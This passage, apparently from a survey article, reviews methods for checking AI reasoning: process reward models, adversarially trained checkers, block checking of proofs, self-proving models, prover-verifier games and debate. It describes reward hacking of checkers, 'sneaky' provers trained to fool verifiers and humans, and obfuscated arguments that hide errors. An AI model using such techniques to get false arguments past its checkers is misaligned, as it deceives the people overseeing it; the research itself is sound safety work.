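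Real attempts are not independent. If a reasoner keeps submitting the same argument in slightly different words, 200 attempts may achieve little more than one. But if it learns from each rejection, it may need far fewer than 200. A sound kernel never accepts an invalid proof, however many attempts the reasoner makes.

False alarms accumulate in a similar way over the steps of a chain. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. If the errors are independent, an honest chain of 50 steps passes with probability:

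```
0.98^50 ≈ 0.36
```

Almost two thirds of honest chains would therefore fail. For 95% of them to pass, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% per step.

A user could allow for false alarms by accepting chains with up to two flags, which would let about 92% of honest chains through. But this would make the checker almost useless against a single decisive mistake. A chain with one real error would still pass about 74% of the time even if the checker caught the error, because one flag is within the limit.

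Published error rates are often much higher than 1% or 2%. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a step checker for reasoning about software tests, and the checker judged 77% of human-verified steps correctly. Its published precision and recall imply that it misjudged between a fifth and a quarter of both the good steps and the bad ones. At those rates, an honest ten-step chain would pass between 6% and 9% of the time.

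### Training against a checker, and training the checker to resist

The calculations so far assume a reasoner that submits attempts at random. But training can push the reasoner towards whatever the checker accepts. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) found that a model optimized against process reward models can score above 0.9 while its true accuracy stays below 4%. *VeriGate* (2026) considers process reward models' scores problematic as a main training reward for the same reason.

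Whether a checker errs by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work may matter more than how often it errs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a small model on tasks with exact permission rules. The model learned to exploit checkers that tended to accept too much, while checkers that tended to reject too much only weakened the training signal. These results come from one narrow family of tasks. If they hold for proofs, the noise in LeanPRM's labels is the less dangerous kind, because most of the errors are sound steps labeled as wrong.

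One proposed defence is to expose the checker to deliberate deception during its own training. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained two models together, each with eight billion parameters. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to turn it into a wrong step that the checker will accept. The checker judges the result. In the lift example, the correct step is 3 × 40 + 20 = 140, and the rewards would be:

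| Generator's version | Checker's decision | Generator's reward | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 (wrong) | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 (wrong) | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 (still correct) | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 (still correct) | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

The two models are trained alternately. Half of the checker's training examples are original correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the checker can still detect the generator's earlier errors. As training progressed, the generator moved from simple miscounting to subtler errors, such as taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

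To decide whether the altered step is wrong, Juneja and colleagues use a program that compares its text, nouns and numbers, and order of operations with those of the reference solution. This avoids the need for human labels, but a correct step can differ from the reference. The program might count the reordered sum in the table as wrong, and the checker would then learn to reject it.

They tested the checker by letting it guide four models through five sets of problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier trained checker, although a simple average of their published scores gives about 2.3. The gain was about five points on OlympiadBench, with a small loss on the set most like the training data. Using the checker as a training reward raised a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended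 only on the final answer.

That last result is encouraging, because real accuracy rose while a model trained against the checker. However, most of the tests measure how often the guided models found the right answer, and Juneja and colleagues do not report how often a new adversary could fool the finished checker. They do report that it repeatedly missed the use of theorems whose conditions don't hold. For example, it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series that does not alternate. They suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors, and the checker can learn only from the deceptive errors in its training data.

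Juneja and colleagues also prove that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof does not establish soundness, because the checker may still accept false steps at an equilibrium. They also explicitly do not claim that their training reaches an equilibrium.

### What smallness buys

People can read the code of a small kernel, but shrinking a neural network doesn't make its parameters readable, and it usually makes the network less accurate. The LeanPRM checker with 0.6 billion parameters labelled 54.0% of the test proofs perfectly, 21 points below the version with four billion. The version with eight billion parameters did almost the same as the four-billion version, at 75.0%.

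The clearest benefit of small trained checkers is that they need little compute. A standard process reward model can score every step of a solution in one pass. The LeanPRM checker takes longer because it writes out its reasoning first, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it on only four GPUs. With checkers this small, a user can check every step of every chain, which would be expensive with a frontier model and slow with Lean.

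A small model with public weights is also easier to audit from the outside. Users can keep a fixed copy, test it on thousands of arguments from their own field, and know that the supplier has not changed it since. The tests give error rates on those arguments, but they do not replace inspecting the checker, and anyone who wants to fool it can run the same tests in private.

A checker's independence from the reasoner depends more on its training than on its size. Of the 26 proofs that all four commercial models mislabelled, the longer-trained LeanPRM checker labelled about 30% perfectly, compared with 8% for the untrained model and 12% for the version trained on PRM800K. Training on labels from Lean therefore seems to have taught it something that the commercial models lack. However, part of the difference comes from labelling conventions. For example, one of the 26 proofs stops before reaching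 its conclusion. The LeanPRM checker flags the last step, as its training rules require, while the commercial models accept all nineteen steps, which are individually true.

The checker's independence is also incomplete because Claude models wrote all the training proofs. It was trained on the kinds of mistakes that Claude makes, so it may be worse at recognising mistakes made by other models or by people.

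Because false alarms and missed errors have such different consequences, a small checker is safer in some roles than in others. If it selects which steps Lean or a person should check, a false alarm wastes some time, and a missed error leaves readers no worse off than having no checker, provided they don't assume that unflagged steps are correct. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Chen, 2025) instead uses a compact model to split a chain of thought into the problem's conditions and separate steps, and either a prompted model or a symbolic solver then checks each step. With the solver, the small model doesn't have to judge whether a step is valid, but any condition it leaves out will be missing from the check.

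## Checking natural-language arguments in isolated blocks

An approach between kernels and trained step scorers borrows only the layout of a formal proof. It divides an argument into parts that each state their assumptions and conclusions, keeps the content in ordinary language, and has a language model check one part at a time. This avoids having to define terms like "kinked cable" in Lean, but every verdict is still a model's judgement, as it is with step scorers.

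### Steps that name their premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When they gave it whole chains of thought to judge, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but also 93% of the faulty ones. They suspected that irrelevant material distracted it, so they designed a format called Natural Program. The reasoner numbers the facts in the question, and then begins each step with the numbers of the statements it uses. The lift example would look like this:

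```
#1  The lift has four cables.
#2  Each cable is rated at 40 kN.
#3  Exactly one cable has a kink.
#4  A kinked cable counts at half its rating, a sound one at its full rating.
#5  (by #2 #4)  The kinked cable counts at 20 kN.
#6  (by #1 #2 #3 #4 #5)  The total is 3 × 40 + 20 = 140 kN.
```

To check line 5, the model receives only lines 2, 4 and 5. A chain passes if all its steps do. GPT-3.5 accepted 85% of the valid chains and caught 54% of the faulty ones this way, for an average of 69%, compared with 52% when it checked whole chains. When it received all the earlier statements instead of only the cited ones, the average was 57%. Limiting the context helped much only when the instructions included a worked example of a check. Without one, the average was 53%.

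The method failed on a puzzle in which each step builds on all the previous ones, so little could be left out. It also missed an error on a question about how many pennies Melanie has. The reasoner converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies, treating "pennies" as an amount of money when the question meant coins. This is the same kind of error as the switch from rating to breaking strength.

Discarding the chains that failed the check made the final answers slightly less accurate, partly because some of those chains had reached the right answer through bad reasoning, such as citing the wrong premise. Rejecting such chains is desirable when the goal is sound arguments.

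### How much the checker should see

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang et al., AAAI 2026) measured the effect of context on a task with no ambiguity. A program starts with a row of four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and repeats this until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In half of the cases, the program changes one digit of one result. The score combines accuracy on correct and faulty cases, as in ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tried on this task, scored 49.5 when it read all the additions together and 98.1 when it saw each addition with only its two inputs. With a single addition to check, the two methods scored about the same.

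Checking a prose step in isolation first requires identifying the premises it uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a model do this after the reasoner had finished. GPT-4o found about 90% of the necessary premises in competition problems. At that rate, if omissions are independent, it would find all the premises of a four-premise step about 66% of the time, and a missing premise can make a correct step look unsupported. Even so, checking steps against the extracted premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

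Mukherjee and colleagues also separate steps that are wrong in themselves from "accumulation errors", which are valid steps that rest on a false one. Suppose a chain wrongly gives the total as 160 kN. The next step, "160 is at least 150, so the lift is permitted", is an accumulation error. An isolated check should accept this step, and the links between steps then show that it depends on a false sum.

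On ordinary written solutions, Fang and colleagues did better with larger blocks and more context, having their model check one paragraph at a time with all the earlier paragraphs included. On one set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.7 when judging whole solutions, 66.5 with extracted premises and 75.2 when checking by paragraph. But closer checking can also cause more false alarms. On olympiad problems, it raised the share of faulty solutions in which Llama 3.3 found the first error from 31% to 57%, while lowering the share of correct solutions the model accepted from 90% to 65%. Narrow context seems to work best when the premises are explicit, and guessing at them can do more harm than good.

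### Pseudo-Formalization

Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the proof so that the premises are explicit before the checking begins. They call the format Pseudo-Formalization. Its unit is a module with three parts, all in ordinary mathematical prose: the premises, a conclusion, and a proof of the conclusion. Two structures connect the modules:

- The dependency graph links each module to the modules whose conclusions its proof uses. It cannot contain a loop, so no argument can rely on its own conclusion.
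- The scope forest shows which premises a module inherits. For example, a lemma may inherit "let S be a vector space" from the proposition it belongs to. Each module has at most one parent, so it cannot inherit conflicting definitions from two places.

The checker receives a module's proof along with the module's own and inherited premises. For any other module that the proof uses, the checker receives the premises and conclusions but not the proof. It assumes that those conclusions are correct and decides whether the proof it is checking works. It must also confirm that this proof has established the premises behind those conclusions. For example, if one module concludes that the total is 160 kN on the premise that no cable has a kink, another module must show that no cable has a kink before using that figure.

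If every verdict is right, each module is correct given the ones it uses, and so the final theorem is correct too.

#### An error in an olympiad proof

Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a proposed solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lemma 4.2 shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. The proof of Lemma 5.1 later cites this result as though it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign.

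The second claim is stronger. The set {1, −2} doesn't contain any number together with its negative, so it satisfies Lemma 4.2, but its elements have different signs. The elements of S may all have the same sign, but the proof has not shown this. In a long solution the two statements may be pages apart, and a reader may remember the earlier one only as "something about signs". The block checker received both statements together and rejected Lemma 5.1.

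#### Why the length of the proof stops mattering

Language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. Barkallah and colleagues prove that, for a well-divided proof, the input for each check has a limit that does not depend on the number of modules. Let L be the maximum length of a module's premises, conclusion or proof, and D the maximum depth of the scope forest. Then:

```
context for one check ≤ c × L × (L + D + 1)
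```

Here c is a constant that depends on the checking procedure. A module has at most D ancestors to inherit premises from. It can use at most L other modules, because naming each one takes at least one character. Each ancestor or used module adds text of length at most proportional to L, and the module's own text accounts for the remaining 1. A proof with 1,000 modules needs 100 times as many checks as a proof with ten, but the limit for each check is the same.

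The theorem covers only the amount of text, not the quality of the verdicts. It also assumes that the proof is already divided into short modules. Putting an entire proof into one module would satisfy the basic format but make the check no easier. For short proofs, the saving is modest. On olympiad solutions, checking a block took about 1,700 input tokens on average, including instructions, compared with 2,600 for checking the whole solution.

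#### From a written proof to a verdict

The full procedure has four stages, and the same general-purpose model can do all the work:

1. Translation. The model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair, strengthen or omit anything. Further calls compare the modules with the original and send discrepancies back for correction. For the olympiad solutions, the model gets three attempts in total. If the third still has discrepancies, the procedure normally continues with it.
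2. Block checking. The model judges each module separately and describes any error.
3. Calibration. The model compares the reported errors with the original proof. It dismisses those that the rewriting introduced and those too minor for the strictness the user has chosen.
4. Repetition. The procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if no run finds an error. Extra runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

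### Results on three sets of proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared this procedure with the same model judging each proof as a whole. They used an existing benchmark, Hard2Verify, and built two of their own:

| | Hard2Verify | Research papers | Refereed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 200 AI solutions to 80 competition problems | 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later reported | 16 AI proofs of research problems, with 24 errors found by experts |
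| What the checker must identify | The faulty step | The faulty theorem or lemma | The error and the reason it is one |
| Checking model | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |

On Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps over eight runs, but block checking wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. Its advantage there was fewer false alarms, as with FaithSieve.

On the research papers, block checking found more of the known errors and raised fewer unmatched objections. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. These errors are hard to find, since the authors had posted the papers without noticing them. The scoring is uncertain in both directions, because an unmatched objection may be a real error that nobody has reported, and an objection to any claim inside a faulty theorem counts as a match even if the mistake is elsewhere in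 the proof.

The refereed proofs are a stricter test of understanding. In a single run, block checking found 66% of the 24 errors and whole-proof judging found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their precision was almost the same (77% and 76%). With more runs, block checking reached 71%, while whole-proof judging hardly improved. But a model decided which objections matched the referees' findings. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the matches credited to block checking and disagreed with two, so its real figures may be lower. They do not describe a similar review for whole-proof judging.

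Block checking costs nine to ten times as much per run as whole-paper judging. Eight runs on a research paper cost about $7.70, compared with 76 cents. That is affordable for a mathematician who wants a second look before submitting a paper, but expensive for a company that wants to check every chatbot reply.

### Which parts of the procedure help

Barkallah and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the procedure and repeated the test on Hard2Verify:

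| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the modules with the original | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Translation into modules, but one check of the whole translation | Worse than the full procedure, better than judging the original as a whole |
| No review of the reported errors in calibration | Worse than judging the original as a whole |
| No translation, and a separate check of each original step with the full solution in view | Fewer false alarms, but about 56 calls to find as many errors as one whole-solution call |
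| No translation, and a separate check of each step with only the problem in view | Worst of all |

Splitting a solution into steps therefore does not explain the benefit on its own. Translation helped even without separate checks, probably because each module has to include a list of its assumptions. Steps in the original solution have no such list, so a checker given only "the total is therefore 140" cannot determine whether it follows from anything.

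The third row complicates the case for isolation. On Hard2Verify, the calibrator reads the entire original solution, grades every step again and may flag errors that the block checks missed. The best-performing procedure therefore combined isolated checks with a reading of the whole solution. Without that second reading, the isolated checks did worse than the method they were meant to replace.

### Calculating what a program can calculate

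A block may contain a sum, and a program can check a sum more reliably than a language model can. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a chain of thought into a simple structured language with four types of step:

- An "assume" step takes a premise from the context.
- A "compute" step contains an expression that a program evaluates, such as `total = 3 * 40 + 20`.
- A "deduce" step names a pattern of reasoning, such as "if A then B, and A, so B". A model decides whether the claim follows from the listed premises by that pattern. There is also a catch-all pattern for inferences that fit none of the others.
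- A "conclude" step states the answer, and a model checks it against the earlier claims.

The program also confirms that each step cites only earlier ones, and it tests any constraint that the translator wrote as a formula. If a check fails, the reasoner receives a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

The share of computation checks the program can handle depends heavily on the subject. It handled 81% on competition mathematics and 62% to 71% on planning a robot's route, but only 3% on family relationships in short stories. The gains in accuracy followed a similar pattern. With the strongest reasoner, the success rate of robot plans rose from 60% to 89%, and the system solved 27 of 30 competition problems instead of 25. On the family stories, a simpler method in which the model checks its own draft did equally well. When a model took over the program's checks, the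 number of competition problems solved fell back to 25.

Tested separately on solutions to primary-school mathematics problems, the checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

Zhong and colleagues also try to stop the reasoner from controlling the premises. A model extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question before it sees the chain of thought, so the chain cannot influence what it records. But a second model then translates the chain and is told to add any further assumptions it finds there, so an invented exemption for the kinked cable could return. The later check tests only whether an assumption is consistent with the context, which is a weaker requirement than being supported by the source.

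### Which manipulations isolation exposes

The four manipulations of the lift example would probably fare as follows under block checking:

| Manipulation | What the block checker can detect |
|---|---|
| False arithmetic | The error, since the whole sum is in one block |
| Invented premise | Nothing wrong with the inference, but the exemption now appears in a list of premises that someone can compare with the source |
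| Switched meaning | The error, if one block defines capacity as rating and another as breaking strength; nothing, if both just write "capacity" |
| Omission | Nothing, because no block mentions the kink |

A separate step has to compare the whole argument with the question. For the refereed proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added a step that compares the theorem a submission proves with the original problem. It rejects submissions that add an assumption, cover only a special case or answer a different question. The Lean tool Comparator makes a similar comparison mechanically, but here a model has to judge whether the two statements agree. For the lift, such a step could reveal that the argument omits a kink mentioned in the source.

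Isolation can also hide an error that spans several blocks. Suppose one block rounds the safety factor from 1.25 to 1.2, which lowers the threshold from 150 kN to 144 kN. Another block gives the total of 140 kN as "about 145". Either change alone would leave the lift forbidden, because 140 is less than 144 and 145 is less than 150. Together they permit it, because 145 is more than 144. A strict checker would reject both changes. But a checker instructed to overlook small slips may accept each one, because a single block doesn't show how narrow the margin is.

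The translator can also hide errors by silently correcting them. The comparison with the original is meant to catch this, as is the calibrator's second reading on Hard2Verify. For the refereed proofs, however, the calibrator may not add errors to blocks that passed, and all the runs use the same translation, so a correction that the comparison misses would hide the error in every run. Errors that the checker reports in these proofs are better protected, because the calibrator can dismiss one only by quoting a passage of the original that supplies the missing reasoning. It may not simply overrule the checker's mathematics.

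### Reliability without a soundness theorem

Each lemma that a model accepts adds some risk of error to the theorems that rest on it, whereas a sound kernel adds no such risk, however many lemmas it accepts. *Danus* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build on a shared store of mathematical facts without deriving them again. One of its theorems depends on 664 such facts, in chains up to 54 deep. If each fact had a 0.1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all 664 were true would be only about 51%.

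The separate verifier in *Danus* almost never accepted a flawed proof, and the agents had to withdraw a stored fact only once. The paper still calls the verifier's precision the "load-bearing assumption" of the design. Human reviewers caught the few known errors at the end, so these results depend partly on their work.

*On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns that a verifier with a low error rate on randomly drawn chains can still fail when a reasoner changes its argument in response to the verdicts.

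Block checking may make it easier to get a false claim past the verifier, because a detailed error report shows the reasoner exactly which block to reword. An honest reasoner can use the report to correct its mistake, but a manipulative one can keep the false claim and vary a few sentences until the block passes. The tests of Pseudo-Formalization measured how well it finds errors in finished proofs that were not written to deceive it.

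## Training a strong reasoner against a weak checker

A reasoner that knows what the checker will look at can reword an argument until it passes. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied checkers that ask random questions, which a reasoner cannot prepare for. They call the reasoner the prover and the checker the verifier. With well-chosen questions, a weak verifier can catch false claims by a prover with unlimited computing power.

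### Interactive proofs

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can study but cannot question. In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting an answer. Two numbers describe its reliability:

```
honest prover, correct answer:   chance of acceptance ≥ 1 − c
any prover, incorrect answer:    chance of acceptance ≤ s
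```

Here c is the completeness error and s is the soundness error. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) sets c to zero. The second condition must hold for every question and every prover, including one that has read the verifier's code.

Suppose a crane operator has two lengths of cable that look identical to them, and a model with a camera claims to see a difference. The operator hides the cables, tosses a coin, and either swaps them or leaves them in place. The model then looks again and has to say whether they have changed places. If the cables differ, an honest model is right every time. If they are identical, nothing the model sees depends on the coin, so its answer has a 50% chance of being right, however powerful the model is. The operator repeats the test with a fresh toss each time:

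| Rounds | Chance that a false claim passes every round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | About one in a million |

The chance of at least one false pass in 200 separate attempts at the 20-round test would be only about 0.02%, compared with 87% for a trained checker with a 1% error rate in the earlier calculation.

Each round halves the error because the coin flips are independent and the model can't influence them. Showing a trained checker the same bad argument 20 times helps much less, since it tends to repeat its mistake. The operator has to keep the swap hidden, because a model that sees it can pass without seeing any difference between the cables. A pass shows only that the cables differ, and the difference may be just a kink or a spot of paint.

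According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. The honest prover may therefore need an impractical amount of computation, although the verifier's work stays manageable.

### Models that prove their answers

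Amit and colleagues apply this idea by training what they call self-proving models. A person writes the verifier as an ordinary program and proves that it is sound. A model then learns to answer questions and to prove to the verifier that its answers are correct.

They tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. Along with its answer, the model sends two whole numbers, a and b. The verifier multiplies the first input by a and the second by b, and adds the results. It accepts if the sum equals the answer and the answer divides both inputs. For 212 and 159, it would decide as follows:

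| Claimed answer | a and b | Sum | Does the answer divide both inputs? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 and −1 | 212 − 159 = 53 | Yes | Accept |
| 106 | 2 and −2 | 424 − 318 = 106 | No, because 159 / 106 = 1.5 | Reject |
| 1 | Any | Always a multiple of 53, so never 1 | Yes | Reject |

This verifier has a soundness error of zero. Every common divisor of the two inputs also divides the sum, so if the sum is itself a common divisor, there can't be a larger one.

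No model can get a wrong answer past this program for any pair of numbers. How often a model manages to prove its right answers is a different matter, and Amit and colleagues could only measure that as an average. They trained a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
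| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The training with rewards started from a weaker model and took more than a month. A user of the model in the second row would have to discard almost 40% of its answers, nearly all of them correct. This makes the model less useful but doesn't let a wrong answer through.

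In the experiment, the model sent one certificate, much as a program's producer does in proof-carrying code, and the verifier asked no random questions, so the results don't show whether models can learn to answer such questions. The method also requires someone to define the correct answer for every input and design a sound verifier for it, and each task needs its own model. For the lift, that person would have to write the permission rule and enter the facts in advance, as with a kernel. Amit and colleagues regard the now widespread practice of rewarding models through automatic checks as an application of their method, but a model trained that way has the same guarantee only if the check is sound.

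### Learning the verifier as well

Nobody knows how to write a sound verifier for ordinary prose. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts hand-crafted verifiers like the one above with learned ones, which can develop their own way of checking. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed training a verifier and a prover together on yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

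Whether this leads to honest proofs depends on who commits to a strategy first:

| Order | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The prover commits first | The verifier can learn from any pattern in the messages, so the prover does best by sending messages without information |
| Both commit at once | The verifier may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send anything useful |
| The verifier commits after seeing the question | The verifier can adopt the rule "always give the right answer to this question", which involves no checking |
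| The verifier commits before seeing the question | A complete and sound way of checking |

The argument for the last row starts with a verifier whose method accepts some false proof. The prover will find and use that proof, so the verifier would do better to switch to a sound method. The prover can then win only by sending genuine proofs where they exist. The two strategies are therefore stable (a Stackelberg equilibrium) only if the verifier's method is complete and sound. This argument assumes that such a method is among the verifier's options and that the prover always finds its best reply, but training neural networks guarantees neither.

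In one test, each image contained a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to suggest where to look, though it could ignore the suggestion. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% when an optimizer adjusted the messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped rejected none. (The published table calls these figures precision, but they must be the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.) Anil and colleagues add that false proofs may still exist but be hard to find.

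### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the game on chains of thought. Their models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since replaced, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The task was school mathematics with known answers. Each round had two phases:

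1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover received instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. As a sneaky one, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Both models then returned to their starting state, so only the verifier's training examples carried over to the next round. These now included tricks that had worked in the previous round.

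*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a sneaky solution to a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The sneaky solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first should multiply Aliya's age by three, not five.

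Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's robustness mainly by how long a new attacker had to train before it could fool the verifier. Attackers needed more steps in later rounds, but they could still beat the verifier described above until round 4. A verifier with ten times as much compute resisted every attack after the initial round for the full 8,000 steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause of either problem.

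A verifier can also do well by recognising a style instead of finding errors. This may have happened early in training, when a tiny classifier could distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. By the last round, the classifier did about as well as guessing.

#### Effects on human judges

The aim was to make solutions easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. A prover trained only for correct answers eventually produced largely unintelligible solutions. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized solutions. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before the training.

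The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as training for correct answers alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone.

The sneaky prover also became harder for people to catch. In a pilot study, ten contractors with a one-minute limit became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to judge also produces a model better at deceiving people, and whoever runs the training has to keep that model out of use.

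The experiment provides limited evidence about reasoning because it requires problems with known answers and counts a solution as correct whenever the final answer is right. Training therefore did not reward the verifier for rejecting a faulty argument that happened to reach the right answer.

#### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, and a translator turns its solution into a form the verifier can check. The translator does much the same job as the rewriting stage of Pseudo-Formalization, but it learns the format from what the verifier accepts. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator generates arguments for wrong answers.

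The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Comparing against that score probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning privately first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score.

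The experiments did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. A translation counted as faithful if its answer matched the solver's, and the translator scored 99.8% on this measure alone. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, a faithful translator presents a wrong answer too. The reward therefore penalised a faithful translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing, but this penalty again requires known answers during training.

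### Flaws that neither side can find

All of these verifiers can read the whole argument. When an argument is too long to read in full, a human judge might have two models debate it. One model breaks its claim into subclaims, the other challenges one of them, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. For example, a debate about a large change to a program might end with the judge looking up which version of a library is in use.

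Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update* (2020), they described the "obfuscated arguments problem", for which they had no solution. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find.

Prime numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051, which equals 83 × 97, is prime, and supports this with two subclaims: no number from 2 to 45 divides it, and no number from 46 to 89 does. The search can stop at 89 because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. The second subclaim is false, and anyone can find the divisor 83. But if the number is hundreds of digits long, both debaters may be unable to find a divisor, even though quick tests can show that one exists.

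The honest opponent then knows that one of the subclaims is false but not which one. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range in half until there are 1,024 pieces, the opponent has to guess the right half ten times in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Repeated halving therefore protects the dishonest debater here, although it protected the operator in the cable test.

In this example, the opponent could show the judge the quick test. In other cases, the judge may not be able to follow the opponent's reasons for doubt. The judge then sees a long argument in which nobody can point to an error, just as they would if the claim were true, and can't reject obfuscated arguments of this kind without also rejecting honest ones. A kernel avoids the problem by checking every step, but it can do this only when somebody has written out every step in a formal language.

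### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither player can find a flaw in the probabilities, Bob wins.

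In a simplified version with the 1,024 ranges, exactly one range contains a divisor, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim of "no divisor here" a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. If Alice bets that one of these probabilities is too low, she will usually win a tiny amount and occasionally lose a huge one, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's probabilities also allow for exactly one false subclaim, which is enough to make Alice's conclusion false. Her obfuscation therefore fails, even though nobody has found the divisor.

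An honest Alice could lose in the same way. If the number really is prime, all her subclaims are true, but she has little to gain from correcting 99.9% to 100%, and her whole argument depends on that difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable, and they require the honest prover to find a stable one, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose a program is acceptable if it passes at least 15 of 20 tests. If Bob lowers his estimate of the chance of passing each test from 90% to 89%, the number of passes he expects drops only from 18 to 17.8, still well above 15.

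An honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable. Even without stability, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to keep out false ones. This may seriously limit its use on chains of thought. Small doubts add up over a long deduction in which every step is necessary, so many valid deductions may be unstable.

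The guarantees also require that both true and false answers have proofs that someone can check with the help of human judgement, and that this judgement is right about the smallest claims. The construction of Bob works only after Alice has fixed her strategy, because it involves playing Alice repeatedly against herself. The main theorem needed repair because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

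### Which provers a guarantee covers

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) asks of each such method whether it limits false acceptances for every prover strategy or only the average error over a set of tasks. The methods above differ a great deal in this respect:

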